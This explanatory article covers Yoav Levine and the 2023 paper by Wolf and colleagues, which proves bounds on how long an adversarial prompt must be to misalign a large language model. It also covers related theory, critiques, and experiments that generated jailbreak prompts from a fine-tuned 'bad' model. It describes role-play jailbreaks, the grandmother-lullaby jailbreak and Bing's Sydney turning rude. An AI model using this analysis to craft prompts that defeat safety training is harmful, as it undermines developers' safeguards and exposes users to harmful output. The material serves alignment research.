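# Yoav Levine and the theoretical limits of aligning large language models

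## Yoav Levine's research and the ideas behind the 2023 paper

Yoav Levine is an Israeli computer scientist who works on the theory of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In April 2023, he and his colleagues posted *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, a paper on the effort to make such models useful and harmless to their users. They proved that, under stated assumptions, if a model keeps any trace of an ill-behaved component, some prompt will bring out the bad behavior. Yotam Wolf and Noam Wies are the paper's equal first authors, and the others are Oshri Avnery, Levine and Amnon Shashua.

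### From physics to language models

Levine came to computer science from physics. Tel Aviv University's page *Dr. Yoav Levine* lists bachelor's degrees in physics and electrical engineering from that university (2014), a master's in physics from the Weizmann Institute (2017) and a doctorate in computer science from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem (2022). Shashua supervised the doctorate. According to *Yoav Levine*, a fellowship profile by the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities, the first plan for the doctorate was to explain the success of neural networks with tools from quantum physics, and to use the networks to study many-body systems, in which large numbers of particles interact. Levine began working on language later, and the thesis title on record at the Hebrew University covers both physics and language. Levine was co-chief scientist of AI21 Labs, an Israeli language-model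 company, at the start of 2023, and has been a senior lecturer at Tel Aviv University since 2025.

Much of the theoretical work proves bounds on what a kind of model can or cannot do. One example is a 2020 paper on the shape of transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer stacks layers of self-attention, an operation that lets each position in a text draw on the others. Its depth is the number of layers, and its width is the number of values it keeps for each position. Researchers at OpenAI had just reported that total size mattered and the ratio of depth to width hardly did. *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention*, showed that this was only partly right.

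Their measure was the separation rank. If the input positions are split into two halves, the network's output can be written as a sum of terms, each a function of one half times a function of the other. The separation rank is the smallest number of terms needed. A rank of 1 means that the network cannot relate the halves, and a high rank means that it can model intricate dependencies between them. While the depth L is below the base-3 logarithm of the width, the logarithm of the rank grows roughly like 3 to the power L, so a shallower network can match a deeper one only by becoming impractically wide. Past that threshold, the logarithm of the rank grows like depth times width, and adding layers no longer has an advantage over adding width.

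The proof concerns a simplified network without the usual normalization steps and activation functions, so Levine and his coauthors also trained ordinary transformers of 6 to 48 layers, with up to 600 million parameters. As predicted, the width at which a deeper network began to outperform a shallower one grew exponentially with depth, and the fit was very close (R² = 0.998). But the required width grew by only about 6% per layer in the fit, while in the theorem it triples with each layer. At the width of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, the threshold is 8 or 9 layers according to the theorem and about 79 according to the fit. GPT-3 had 96 layers, and Levine and his coauthors judged it too deep for its size. The proof gave the right form of the law, but the constants had to come from experiments. This distinction is relevant to the alignment paper, which also pairs a theorem about an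 idealized model with measurements on real ones.

Levine presented this line of work as practical guidance. According to the abstract of his January 2023 lecture at the Technion, *Theoretical and practical principles for designing, training, and deploying huge language models*, the framework guided the design and scale of DeepMind's Chinchilla, BigScience's BLOOM and AI21's Jurassic-1.

Levine's applied and evaluation work is broader. The dblp bibliography page *Yoav Levine* lists a 2023 paper on retrieval-augmented models, which draw on external documents, and STEER (2024), a test of economic rationality. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that lists Levine at Stanford, found that only 9 of 30 models came with enough information to tell whether test questions had leaked into the training data. Two further papers,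 again with Shashua, came from a group called AAI. In *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework with guarantees for reliably breaking hard problems into parts. In *FormulaOne*, Beniamini, Dor and colleagues (2025) built 120 hard algorithmic problems on graphs. OpenAI's o3 solved under 1% of them in mid-2025, even with ten attempts at each.

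None of this is about AI risk, and Levine's views on alignment are on record only in co-authored papers.

### Prompts, probabilities and Bayes' rule

A language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over text. It gives every string a probability, which it builds up piece by piece from the probability of each next word (strictly, each token, a word or part of one) given everything before it. The prompt is the text that the model receives before it writes its reply. Prompting changes nothing inside the model's weights. It selects, out of all the texts to which the model gives some probability, those that begin with the prompt, and the reply is a random draw from their continuations:

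P(reply | prompt) = P(prompt followed by reply) / P(prompt)

Pretraining fits this distribution to a vast body of text, much of it from the web, that includes insults, lies and bad advice. Developers then apply alignment training, which makes wanted behavior more likely and unwanted behavior less likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge sample replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers adjust the language model's weights so that it produces more replies that the second model scores highly. A method that takes less work is the aligning prompt, a text that the developer places before the user's and that describes, for example, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

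Both methods change how likely a model is to produce particular outputs, and users soon found ways to reverse those changes. An adversarial prompt is designed to make a model behave in a way its developers tried to prevent. Some are short strings found by computer search. In the kind that became famous in early 2023 as the "jailbreak", the user asks the model to play a malicious character, who then answers requests the assistant would have refused.

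Wolf and colleagues use Bayes' rule, applied to a mixture of two sources, to explain why a piece of text can undo training. Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, answer messages from the same unsigned account. Ann writes 99 of every 100 messages and Ben writes the other one. Ben ends 80% of his sentences with an exclamation mark and Ann ends 20% of hers with one. The rest end with a full stop, and both writers choose each ending independently of the others. Before anyone reads a message, the odds that Ben wrote it are 1 to 99. For each sentence read, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the probability that Ben would end it that way, divided by the probability that Ann would. An exclamation mark therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a full stop divides them by 4.

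| Exclamation marks in a row | Odds, Ben to Ann | Chance that Ben is writing | Chance that the next sentence has one too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 21% |
| 2 | 16 to 99 | 14% | 28% |
| 4 | 256 to 99 | 72% | 63% |
| 6 | 4,096 to 99 | 98% | 79% |

The last column is the one that matters for language models. After six sentences, the account as a whole behaves almost exactly like Ben, even though neither Ann's habits nor Ben's have changed. Making Ben rarer helps surprisingly little. If he wrote one message in 10,000 rather than one in 100, it would take only three or four more exclamation marks to get the same result, because each one multiplies the odds that Ben is writing, while the starting odds count only once. The account could never come to behave like Ben only if he wrote none of the messages, because the starting odds would then be zero and multiplying them would have no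 effect.

The example also illustrates KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, averaged over text from the first. When Ben is writing, four sentences in five multiply the odds by 4 and one in five divides them by 4, so the logarithm of the odds rises on average by 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.83, per sentence. This is the KL divergence of Ben from Ann. A larger divergence means fewer sentences are needed to tell the two apart.

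### Learning from the prompt

A month before the alignment paper, three of its five authors had used the same reasoning for a friendlier purpose. The puzzle was in-context learning. Show a large model a few solved examples in the prompt, such as film reviews each followed by "positive" or "negative", and it will often label the next review correctly, though its weights have not changed and its pretraining text contained few documents that look like such a list. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, offered a proof that this has to happen under certain conditions. (The acknowledgments thank Wolf and Avnery, the other two authors of the alignment paper.)

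They treat pretraining text as a mixture of hidden tasks. Each document comes from one task, but the model isn't told which. Each task has its own distribution over text and its own share of the mixture. A prompt made of k examples from one task is therefore evidence about which task it came from. The central lemma compares the probability of the prompt under the true task with its probability under any other task. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum of k nearly independent terms, one per example, so it settles close to k times the average term. That average is the KL divergence between the tasks, apart from a correction for the artificial line breaks between examples. The weight on the other tasks therefore shrinks exponentially with both the number of examples and the divergence. Once that weight is small enough, the model predicts almost as if it had been trained on the true task alone.

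The authors derive from this a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, the standard form in learning theory. For any error ε and any failure chance δ, some number of examples brings the model within ε of the best possible error rate with probability at least 1 − δ, and that number grows only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. The number depends on the logarithm of the true task's share of the mixture, so a rare task needs few extra examples. An earlier analysis by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues applied only to an infinite number of examples and a narrower class of mixtures.

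Surprisingly, the lemma still holds when someone scrambles the labels in the prompt at random, because the reviews themselves are enough to identify the task. On this account, the examples help the model identify a task it learned in pretraining and teach it little that is new. Consistent with this, experiments from 2022 had found that random labels barely hurt performance.

Wies and colleagues call their assumptions mild, and some are. Every task must have a share of the mixture above some fixed minimum, and passages on either side of a line break must be nearly independent within a task. The requirement that tasks be distinguishable is stronger. The lemma needs a KL divergence between tasks of more than 8 × log(1/(c₁c₂)), where c₁ is at most 1 and c₂ is a floor under the probability of every possible next character. With an alphabet of 100 characters, c₂ cannot exceed 1/100, so the threshold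 is at least 37 in natural logarithms, about as much evidence as 44 of Ben's sentences. A long example might provide that much, but a short one is unlikely to. The proof also doesn't cover tasks that are absent from the mixture, although other researchers had already reported that models can learn some of these from a prompt. The paper lists this gap as an open question.

Researchers have continued to use the Bayesian picture. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares trained models with two ideal Bayesian predictors, one whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training and one whose prior covers the whole family those tasks came from. The second partly addresses the missing case, since it can handle tasks not seen in training.

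### Characters in a mixture

The hidden variable can be a character as well as a task. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models infer from a prompt what sort of person wrote it and continue accordingly. In March 2023, Cleo Nardo's post *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* developed a similar idea into a theory of why chatbots go wrong. In Nardo's account, a model is a superposition of all the processes that could have written the text so far, and each new piece of text updates the weight given to each process in a roughly Bayesian way. When a developer describes a polite assistant, polite characters gain weight, but the description also fits a character who is only pretending to be polite. Nardo calls the sincere character the luigi and the pretender the waluigi, after a Nintendo hero and his spiteful double.

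The post is named after Nardo's claim that training a model toward a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Nardo gives several reasons. Rules tend to turn up in texts where somebody breaks them. Pinning down a character takes a lot of description, but reversing that description is then enough to specify the opposite character. Stories that introduce a hero usually introduce a matching villain too. These are plausible remarks about fiction and web forums, but Nardo doesn't measure how much they matter in a trained model.

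Nardo also conjectures that long conversations drift toward the waluigi, because a hostile remark is stronger evidence for the waluigi than a civil sentence is for the luigi. If the waluigi makes an openly hostile remark in 5% of sentences and the luigi in 0.1%, one such remark multiplies the odds of the waluigi by 50, while a civil sentence lowers them by only 5%. It would then take about 78 civil sentences to cancel one hostile remark. As evidence, Nardo cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which in a collection of conversations from early 2023 became rude and never became polite again.

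The asymmetry is real, but it doesn't imply drift, because outbursts are rare in exact proportion to their strength as evidence. When a Bayesian mixture is updated on its own output, Bayes' rule implies that each component's expected weight after the next sentence equals its current weight. A waluigi that starts with 1% of the weight therefore takes over, on average, in at most 1% of conversations, however long they run. Drift requires an outside influence, and the obvious candidate is a user who chooses what to write. The Sydney transcripts can't settle the matter, since people collect and share the conversations that go badly.

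Nardo's point about RLHF is stronger. If the pretender gives the same replies as the sincere character while the raters are watching, the raters cannot tell them apart, and training rewards both equally.

Wolf and colleagues cite Andreas and Nardo for the idea of a model as a mixture of characters, and the in-context learning paper for how a model adapts to its prompt. They also take up a cautious version of Nardo's title claim. They report preliminary indications that RLHF makes undesired behaviors easier to distinguish from the rest of the model's output, which could make those behaviors easier to prompt, but they leave the question to future work. Their ill-behaved component can be the share of the distribution that comes from the nastier sources in the training data, brought out by an adversarial prompt. It need not be the assistant's mirror image, a pretender, or any other literary character.

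## How the framework works and what it proves

Wolf and colleagues call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds (BEB). It turns the loose idea of a model as a mixture of characters into definitions exact enough to support a proof. The paper changed a good deal between its first preprint in April 2023 and its publication at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2024. The definitions and theorems below follow the published version unless noted, and the theorems are numbered 1 to 5, as in the later preprint.

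### Scoring behavior

In this framework, a behavior is a quality such as politeness or helpfulness. Each behavior has a scoring function B, which gives every sentence a number from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The same sentence can score well on one behavior and badly on another. For example, a rude order to see a doctor at once is helpful but impolite, while a courteous suggestion to stop trying to quit smoking is polite but unhelpful. The framework assumes that every sentence has a true score and does not specify how to measure it.

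The behavior expectation is the average score of the sentence that the model writes next. For a model with distribution P and a prompt s,

B_P(s) = average of B(next sentence), with the next sentence drawn from P(· | s)

With an empty prompt, this number measures how well aligned the model is before any user input. Alignment training is meant to raise it, and an adversarial prompt lowers it.

### Splitting the model in two

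The central assumption is that the model's distribution is a weighted sum of two others:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved component, and α (alpha) is the prior weight, the share of P₋ before any prompt. One could split the distribution by assigning the nastier sources of training data to P₋ and the rest to P₊. The split alone is a weak assumption, because in any division of a distribution in two, one part scores at least as well as the whole and the other no better. The theorem also requires the two parts to differ reliably, and two more numbers measure how much they differ.

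The badness level γ (gamma) is a negative number that the behavior expectation of P₋ does not exceed after any prompt. A component that is rude after most prompts but turns civil after a sufficiently civil one does not meet this condition.

Distinguishability β (beta) measures evidence. Let P₋ write n sentences, call them s, and then let it write one more. On average, the log ratio for that extra sentence must exceed β:

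average of log [ P₋(next sentence | s) / P₊(next sentence | s) ] > β

This must hold for every n ≥ 0. The left side is the KL divergence between the components, measured one sentence at a time. For Ben and Ann, it was 0.83 for every sentence. In the April 2023 version, Wolf and colleagues required the divergence to stay above β after every possible prompt. The published definition requires this only on average, over text that P₋ would generate, so the theorem now assumes less.

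The mixture applies to whole texts. One component or the other writes everything from the first sentence to the last, just as Ann or Ben wrote the whole of a message. Bayes' rule therefore gives the ill-behaved component's weight after a prompt s:

weight of P₋ after s = 1 / ( 1 + [(1 − α)/α] × [P₊(s)/P₋(s)] )

The prompt enters this formula only through the ratio of its probabilities under the two components, so whether it asks for anything bad makes no difference in the formula. Hebrew University's *A Theoretical Framework for Analyzing (Mis)-Alignment of Large Language Models*, a plain-language summary of the paper, describes effective prompts as "more typical" of the ill-behaved component than of the well-behaved one.

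### The main theorem

A model is γ-prompt-misalignable if, for every margin ε (epsilon) above zero, some prompt brings its behavior expectation below γ + ε. A smaller margin may require a longer prompt.

Theorem 1 then reads as follows. Suppose that a model splits into P₋ and P₊ with a prior weight α above zero, that P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ for some β above zero, and that the behavior expectation of P₋ is at most γ after every prompt. Then the model is γ-prompt-misalignable, and a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

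(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

All logarithms are natural.

The theorem shows that an adversarial prompt can lower the model's average score to γ, which may be well above −1. For example, a component whose sentences score −1 in 60% of cases and +1 in the other 40%, regardless of the prompt, has an average score of −0.2, so it qualifies as ill-behaved with γ = −0.2. An adversarial prompt can make the whole model behave like this component, but the model will still write a good sentence four times out of ten. The theorem implies almost uniformly bad output only if the component is almost uniformly bad.

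In the April 2023 version, Wolf and colleagues wrote informally that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt makes it do so with probability 1. The formal theorem in the same version was narrower. It required a persistent ill-behaved component, which is more than an occasional bad sentence, and concluded that the average score approaches γ. The abstract of the published paper adds that the result holds "within the limits of this framework".

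### Why the theorem holds

The proof adapts the argument Wies and colleagues used for in-context learning, but drops their requirement that successive passages be nearly independent. It has three steps.

The first step is to find a prompt. For a text of n sentences, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) is a sum of n terms, one for each sentence given those before it. Over texts sampled from P₋, each term averages more than β, so the sum averages more than nβ. At least one text must reach that average, and it becomes the prompt. This text is more than e^(βn) times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. In effect, each sentence multiplies the odds in favor of the ill-behaved component by about e^β.

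The odds start at α/(1 − α), which may be tiny, and the prompt multiplies them by more than e^(βn). This factor grows without limit as the prompt gains sentences, so the odds eventually become large however small α is, unless α is zero.

The last step turns odds into behavior. Let w be the weight of P₋ after the prompt. The model's behavior expectation is then w times that of P₋ plus (1 − w) times that of P₊. Scores lie between −1 and +1, so the two components' averages differ by at most 2, and the model's average differs from that of P₋ by at most 2(1 − w). This is less than 2e^(−βn)/α. With n set to the length in the theorem, the difference comes to less than ε/2. Since P₋ itself averages γ or lower, the model's score is below γ + ε. (The log 4 is slightly generous, and log 2 would do.)

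Wolf and colleagues claim the guarantee only for the next sentence, and point out that judging a long reply would require a function that scores the whole reply. The mixture assumption implies somewhat more, because with probability w the entire rest of the text comes from P₋, and each of its sentences then has an average score of γ or lower. But sentence scores cannot determine whether a reply is harmful as a whole. A reply that tries to give dangerous instructions but gets them wrong, for example, can consist of bad sentences without being harmful overall.

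### A worked example

Suppose that log 1/α = 20, which makes α about 2 in a billion, and that β = 10 and ε = 0.1. The bound is (20 + 2.30 + 1.39)/10 = 2.37, so three sentences are enough.

Suppose also that the ill-behaved component has an average score of −0.8 after every prompt, the well-behaved component has an average score of +0.9, and each sentence multiplies the odds by exactly e^10, or about 22,000.

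| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, ill-behaved to well-behaved | Weight of the ill-behaved component | Behavior expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 485 million | 0.0000002% | +0.90 |
| 1 | 1 to 22,000 | 0.005% | +0.90 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | +0.05 |
| 3 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% | −0.80 |

The model's behavior changes abruptly. After one sentence it looks unchanged, although the prompt has already supplied half the evidence needed for even odds. For a simplified score, in which a bad sentence counts 0 and a good one counts 1, Wolf and colleagues show that the behavior expectation stays below 1/(1 + e^(βn − log 1/α)). This bound is nearly flat at first, falls steeply around n = (log 1/α)/β, and then levels off near zero. With the numbers above, it falls most steeply at two sentences.

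Better alignment training, meaning a smaller α, raises the bound only slightly here. Making α a thousand times smaller adds log 1,000 = 6.9 to the bracket, which raises the bound by 0.7 of a sentence, to 3.06. Raising the bound to 100 sentences would require an α of about 10^−433.

Distinguishability, β, affects the bound much more, because it divides the whole expression. Halving β doubles the bound. Training can therefore make bad behavior rarer and easier to elicit at the same time, which is how RLHF could have the effect that Wolf and colleagues suspect. If training cut α from e^−20 to e^−30, a factor of 22,000, but also doubled β to 20, the bound would fall from 2.37 sentences to 1.68.

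They used the same trade-off to explain role-play jailbreaks. In the April 2023 version, they also split the model into many components, which they called personas. Under a stricter assumption about how evidence accumulates, they showed that a prompt can make one persona dominate all the others, and that the prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of personas. Even a malicious persona that is far rarer than bad behavior in general may take fewer sentences to bring out, if the model has learned it distinctly enough.

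The evidence doesn't have to arrive at a constant rate either. The theorem still holds if the divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n^η as the text gets longer, for some η (eta) below 1, because the total evidence still grows without limit. With η = 1/2, the bound in the example rises from 2.37 sentences to about 5.6. If the evidence shrank so fast that its total stayed finite, this proof would not work for a small enough α.

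These figures are all lengths at which an adversarial prompt can succeed. Shorter adversarial prompts may exist, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, since a single sentence can carry far more evidence than the average one. In the April 2023 version, they concluded that developers could gain safety by limiting the length of interactions. An upper bound on the shortest adversarial prompt cannot support that conclusion, which requires a cap on the evidence in any one sentence. That version did include such a cap, a constant c that the log ratio of a sentence never exceeds, but used it only for other theorems. With the cap, reaching even odds requires at least about (log 1/α)/c sentences, so a length limit below that would offer protection. The published version replaces the cap with a limit on variance, which still allows a single sentence to carry exceptionally strong evidence.

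### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can use best-of-n sampling, in which the system draws n replies and returns the one that a scoring function rates highest. According to Theorem 4, this adds log n to the bracket. For n = 100, that is 4.6, or 0.46 of a sentence, which raises the bound to 2.83 sentences, so three are still enough.

This happens because the weight of P₋ approaches 1 so quickly. One draw from the well-behaved component is enough to give an acceptable reply, so the attack works only if all 100 draws come from P₋. In the example, the chance that they all do is 1 in 2^100 after two sentences and 99.5% after three.

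The proof has a gap, however. It treats every draw from P₋ as a bad reply, but the premises make these draws bad only on average. A hundred draws from the earlier component that writes good sentences 40% of the time will almost certainly include a good one. The scoring function will select it, so the average score will stay near +1 however long the prompt is. Theorem 4 therefore needs a stronger premise. It would be enough, for instance, if no sentence from P₋ ever scored above γ. When most but not all of a component's sentences are bad, best-of-n sampling with an accurate scoring function is a much better defense than the theorem suggests.

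### Aligning prompts

An aligning prompt works against the user's prompt directly, since it supplies evidence for the well-behaved component before the user begins. To bound its effect, Theorem 2 needs three more quantities:

- β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence that each sentence from P₊ gives in favor of P₊.
- σ (sigma) limits how much the evidence varies: over n sentences, the variance of the log ratio stays below nσ².
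- δ (delta) is the chance that the aligning prompt, which the theorem treats as a random sample from P₊, happens to be stronger than the formula allows for.

The premises become stricter too. P₋ must remain distinguishable from P₊ after any text that ends in a bad sentence, and P₊ must always be less likely than P₋ to write a given bad sentence. With an aligning prompt of k sentences, the following length is then enough, with probability at least 1 − δ:

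(length in Theorem 1) + (β′/β) × k + (σ/β) × √(k/δ) + 1

The final 1 is a bad sentence at the start of the user's prompt, which brings the difference between the components back into play.

For one behavior, Wolf and colleagues estimated β′/β at 1.5 and σ/β at 0.35. With these ratios, a five-sentence aligning prompt and δ = 0.1, the bound in the example is 2.37 + 7.5 + 2.47 + 1 = 13.3, so 14 sentences are enough, compared with three before. The aligning prompt can lower the log-odds from −20 to about −120, and each sentence of the user's prompt then raises them by 10.

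The required length thus grows in proportion to the length of the aligning prompt but only with the logarithm of 1/α. Adding one sentence to the aligning prompt can raise the bound by 1.5 sentences, as much as making α about three million times smaller would. But every aligning prompt is finite, so a long enough reply to it exists. Developers write such prompts by hand, as instructions, so it is uncertain how well a random sample from P₊ represents them.

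### Conversations

In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the text it continues. Early on, these replies almost certainly come from the well-behaved component, so a refusal is further evidence for P₊, and the user has to outweigh it just as if the developer had put it there. Under Theorem 3, this takes β′/β sentences for each sentence of the reply, plus an allowance for chance and one bad sentence to restore the distinction. Theorem 2 has much the same requirement for the aligning prompt, but the allowance in Theorem 3 is somewhat larger because the estimate has to hold for every reply at once.

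With the same ratios and δ = 0.1, three replies of two sentences each raise the bound from 2.37 sentences to about 22.5, spread over the user's turns. So for the same effort, the theorem guarantees an attacker more from a single long prompt than from a gradual approach. Gradual attacks aren't necessarily harder in practice, since both numbers are upper bounds.

The feedback also works in the opposite direction, because once P₋ dominates, the model's replies come from P₋ and tend to confirm it. In the April 2023 version, Wolf and colleagues proved that after a prompt lowers a model's score to γ, the score stays below γ/2 until the conversation has added an amount of text proportional to the prompt's length.

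### From one prompt to most prompts

Theorem 1 asserts that a suitable prompt exists, and for all it shows, that prompt could be one freak text among trillions. Theorem 5 rules this out by using σ, this time for text from P₋. If someone draws a prompt at random from P₋, it brings the score below γ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that its length exceeds both of these:

(2/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) and 4σ²/(β²δ)

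The first expression is twice the length in Theorem 1 because the proof relies on only half the average evidence from a typical prompt. In the example, with δ = 0.1, the two expressions equal 4.7 and 4.9 sentences, so a prompt of five sentences from the ill-behaved component succeeds at least 90% of the time.

At 99%, the second expression rises to 49 sentences. Most of that increase probably comes from the method of proof, which relies on Cantelli's inequality. The inequality uses only the mean and variance of the evidence, so it must hold for even the worst distribution with those values. Far fewer sentences would be enough if the evidence from different sentences were close to independent and had few extreme values.

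Theorem 5 also suggests a way to produce adversarial prompts by sampling them from P₋. But P₋ is a term in an equation, and nobody can extract it from a trained model and run it, so Wolf and colleagues trained a separate model to stand in for it in their experiments.

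## Whether real models meet the assumptions

### A component that stays bad

Wolf and colleagues split a model by the sources of its training data, which is always possible. The ill-behaved part must also stay bad after every prompt, which is a harder requirement. A part drawn from nasty websites may not meet it, because even the worst forum has polite threads, and a prompt that resembles one will probably get a polite continuation.

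This matters because a model can have a nonzero chance of misbehaving that no prompt can raise. For example, if a model ignores its prompt, each sentence it writes might be bad with the same nonzero probability p, regardless of what came before.

The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because the model has no persistently ill-behaved component. Suppose it had one, with prior weight α, that wrote only bad sentences. The whole model would then write n bad sentences in a row with probability at least α. But the probability of such a run is p^n, so α can be at most p^n. If p is 1%, that is 10^−20 for ten sentences and 10^−200 for a hundred. Since the limit holds for every n and approaches zero as n grows, α must be zero.

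The same problem arises if the component is bad only on average. If every sentence scores either +1 or −1, a component whose average score stays below zero after every prompt writes mostly bad sentences in the long run. The prompt-ignoring model would write a 20-sentence text with at least half its sentences bad about once in 600 trillion attempts, and longer texts of that kind even less often.

The maximum length of real prompts doesn't make the theorem useful here. If texts stop at N sentences, a component that produces only bad sentences does exist, with weight p^N. After a prompt of n bad sentences, its weight rises to p^(N−n), which reaches 1 only when the prompt has used all N sentences and left no room for a reply.

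A nonzero chance of a bad sentence is therefore far too weak a premise. Nearly every language model meets it, since the usual design gives every possible sentence at least a tiny probability. Yet the 2023 abstract stated the result for any behavior with "a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". Wolf and colleagues later added a caveat to the abstract that makes the claim accurate, but a reader has to go to the definitions to learn that the caveat excludes the model that ignores its prompt.

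A model might also switch character partway through a text. Suppose a bad character turns good with a chance of 5% after each sentence, and a good one turns bad with a chance of 0.1%. Over a long text, about 2% of the sentences are bad, so by the same reasoning as before, no persistently bad component has positive weight and the theorem does not apply. But this model is easier to attack than the theorem suggests. If one bad sentence multiplies the odds of a bad character by e^10, as in the earlier worked example, a single such sentence makes the next one bad with a probability of about 91%. A long aligning prompt would hardly help, because the chance of a switch keeps the odds of a bad character from falling much below 1 to 1,000. Under the theorem's assumptions, by contrast, each further sentence of an aligning prompt adds protection.

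### What readers objected to

Much of the criticism of the premise appeared in comments on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, studied whether a model can learn to produce text that its training only ever penalized. Roger was working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Under the forum version of the paper, a reader asked how it related to the paper by Wolf and colleagues. A commenter, apparently Roger, replied that their paper was "mostly misleading". The commenter argued that if one assumes that a model is 99% friendly and 1% malicious, and that a long enough prompt can distinguish the two, it is obvious that a long enough prompt will make the model say bad things. The commenter did see some value in the paper as a formal version of the idea that language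 models simulate characters, and praised the bounds that follow from slightly sharper assumptions.

The charge of obviousness is mostly fair for the main theorem, since the example of Ann and Ben contains nearly all of it. It is less fair for the bounds on aligning prompts and conversations, which few people would guess without doing the algebra. The paper states its assumptions openly in the definitions but did not in the first abstract, so it could mislead someone who read only that abstract.

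Another comment in the same thread linked to an attempted counterexample elsewhere on the forum, in which a model writes "A" 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time it writes "C" if the prompt is empty and "B" if it is not, and only "C" counts as bad. One can split the model into a part that always writes "A" and a part that writes "B" or "C". The two parts never write the same thing, so they are perfectly distinguishable, and with an empty prompt the second part always writes "C". But no prompt makes the whole model write "C" more than 20% of the time, which seemed to refute the theorem.

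Another reader pointed out that the definition requires the ill-behaved part to be bad after every prompt, while the one in the counterexample becomes harmless after any non-empty prompt. The critic had misread the definition as requiring only one prompt with a bad result, and withdrew the counterexample. The critic still found little to learn from the theorem, since it assumes a component that is always bad and evidence that always accumulates. A third participant supplied the model that ignores its prompt and the objection about switching characters, but viewed the paper more favorably. People who discuss the Waluigi effect often assume that a model infers a character from its prompt in a Bayesian way, and the theorem makes the argument exact for anyone who accepts that assumption.

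Some readers took more from the paper than it proves. In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter cited it as proof that nobody can fix jailbreaking, because a prompt can raise the probability of any possible behavior arbitrarily close to 1. When challenged, the commenter reread the paper and retracted the claim about probability. The retraction was correct, since the theorem shows only that a prompt can lower the average score to γ. The commenter still maintained that jailbreaks work well enough in practice, which is a separate and better-supported claim.

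The challenger also argued that cryptographic systems have adversarial inputs too, namely the correct passwords, and are secure because finding one is too hard. This is a good answer to a proof that adversarial prompts merely exist. It is weaker against Theorem 5, under which most sufficiently long samples from the ill-behaved component work as adversarial prompts. An attacker then needs a usable imitation of that component, which in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues took access to the model's weights and a few hundred example sentences.

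Many jailbreaks don't seem to involve a change of character. In one well-known case, a user claims that a late grandmother used to sing the recipe for napalm as a lullaby, and asks to hear it again. A model that complies may still be playing the kind assistant and have treated a silly story as true. In the framework's terms, the bad sentence would then come from the well-behaved component, and the theorem doesn't address how to provoke it.

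### Measuring distinguishability

The premise that each further sentence supplies evidence is easier to test, at least by proxy. Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B chat, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta trained with RLHF and released in 2023, and that far stronger models have since replaced. To get an ill-behaved stand-in, they fine-tuned a copy on statements expressing the bad side of a behavior. The statements came from a collection by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which has 500 good and 500 bad statements for each of more than 100 behaviors. The main experiments cover two of these behaviors, agreeableness and hostility to immigration.

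In one experiment, the unmodified chat model served as the well-behaved component. The bad model generated prompts of increasing length and then 64 eight-token continuations of each, and the researchers averaged the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for these continuations. For agreeableness, the resulting KL divergence stayed between about 20 and 30, which gives β = 20 and β′ = 30. The variance grew by at most about 50 per sentence, so σ² = 50. For hostility to immigration, β was a little over half as large.

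A divergence of 20 over eight tokens is very large, since it means each token is typically about 12 times as likely under the bad model as under the chat model. Eight tokens make a short sentence, and the divergence over a longer one can only be greater, so the estimate is if anything too low. When the researchers put a neutral passage before the prompt, the divergence fell, but it returned to about 20 after one bad sentence. Theorem 2 relies on this kind of recovery.

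These numbers show that two models with opposite training write very differently, but not that the chat model contains anything like the bad model as a component. A second experiment tested this more directly. It treated the chat model as the full mixture and gave it prompts written by a bad model. If the chat model is such a mixture, the divergence between the two should start near log 1/α, fall by about β with each sentence, and then flatten out near zero. The measured divergence did fall, and a line fitted to the first three sentences put the turning point, (log 1/α)/β, at three sentences.

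The replies changed at about the same point. The researchers took ten prompts of at least ten sentences, drew 32 replies after each sentence, and judged by hand whether the first sentence of each reply was good or bad. After one sentence, all the replies were good. After about three, the model's behavior turned bad, and an aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. In between, each reply either was openly bad or tried to avoid the behavior, as one would expect from a mixture.

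This supports the theory, because the timing of the change in behavior matches a number fitted to a different quantity. But the two experiments agree less well on β. Wolf and colleagues put log 1/α between 18 and 30 for these behaviors, so a turning point of three sentences requires a β between 6 and 10. The direct comparison gave 20 for agreeableness.

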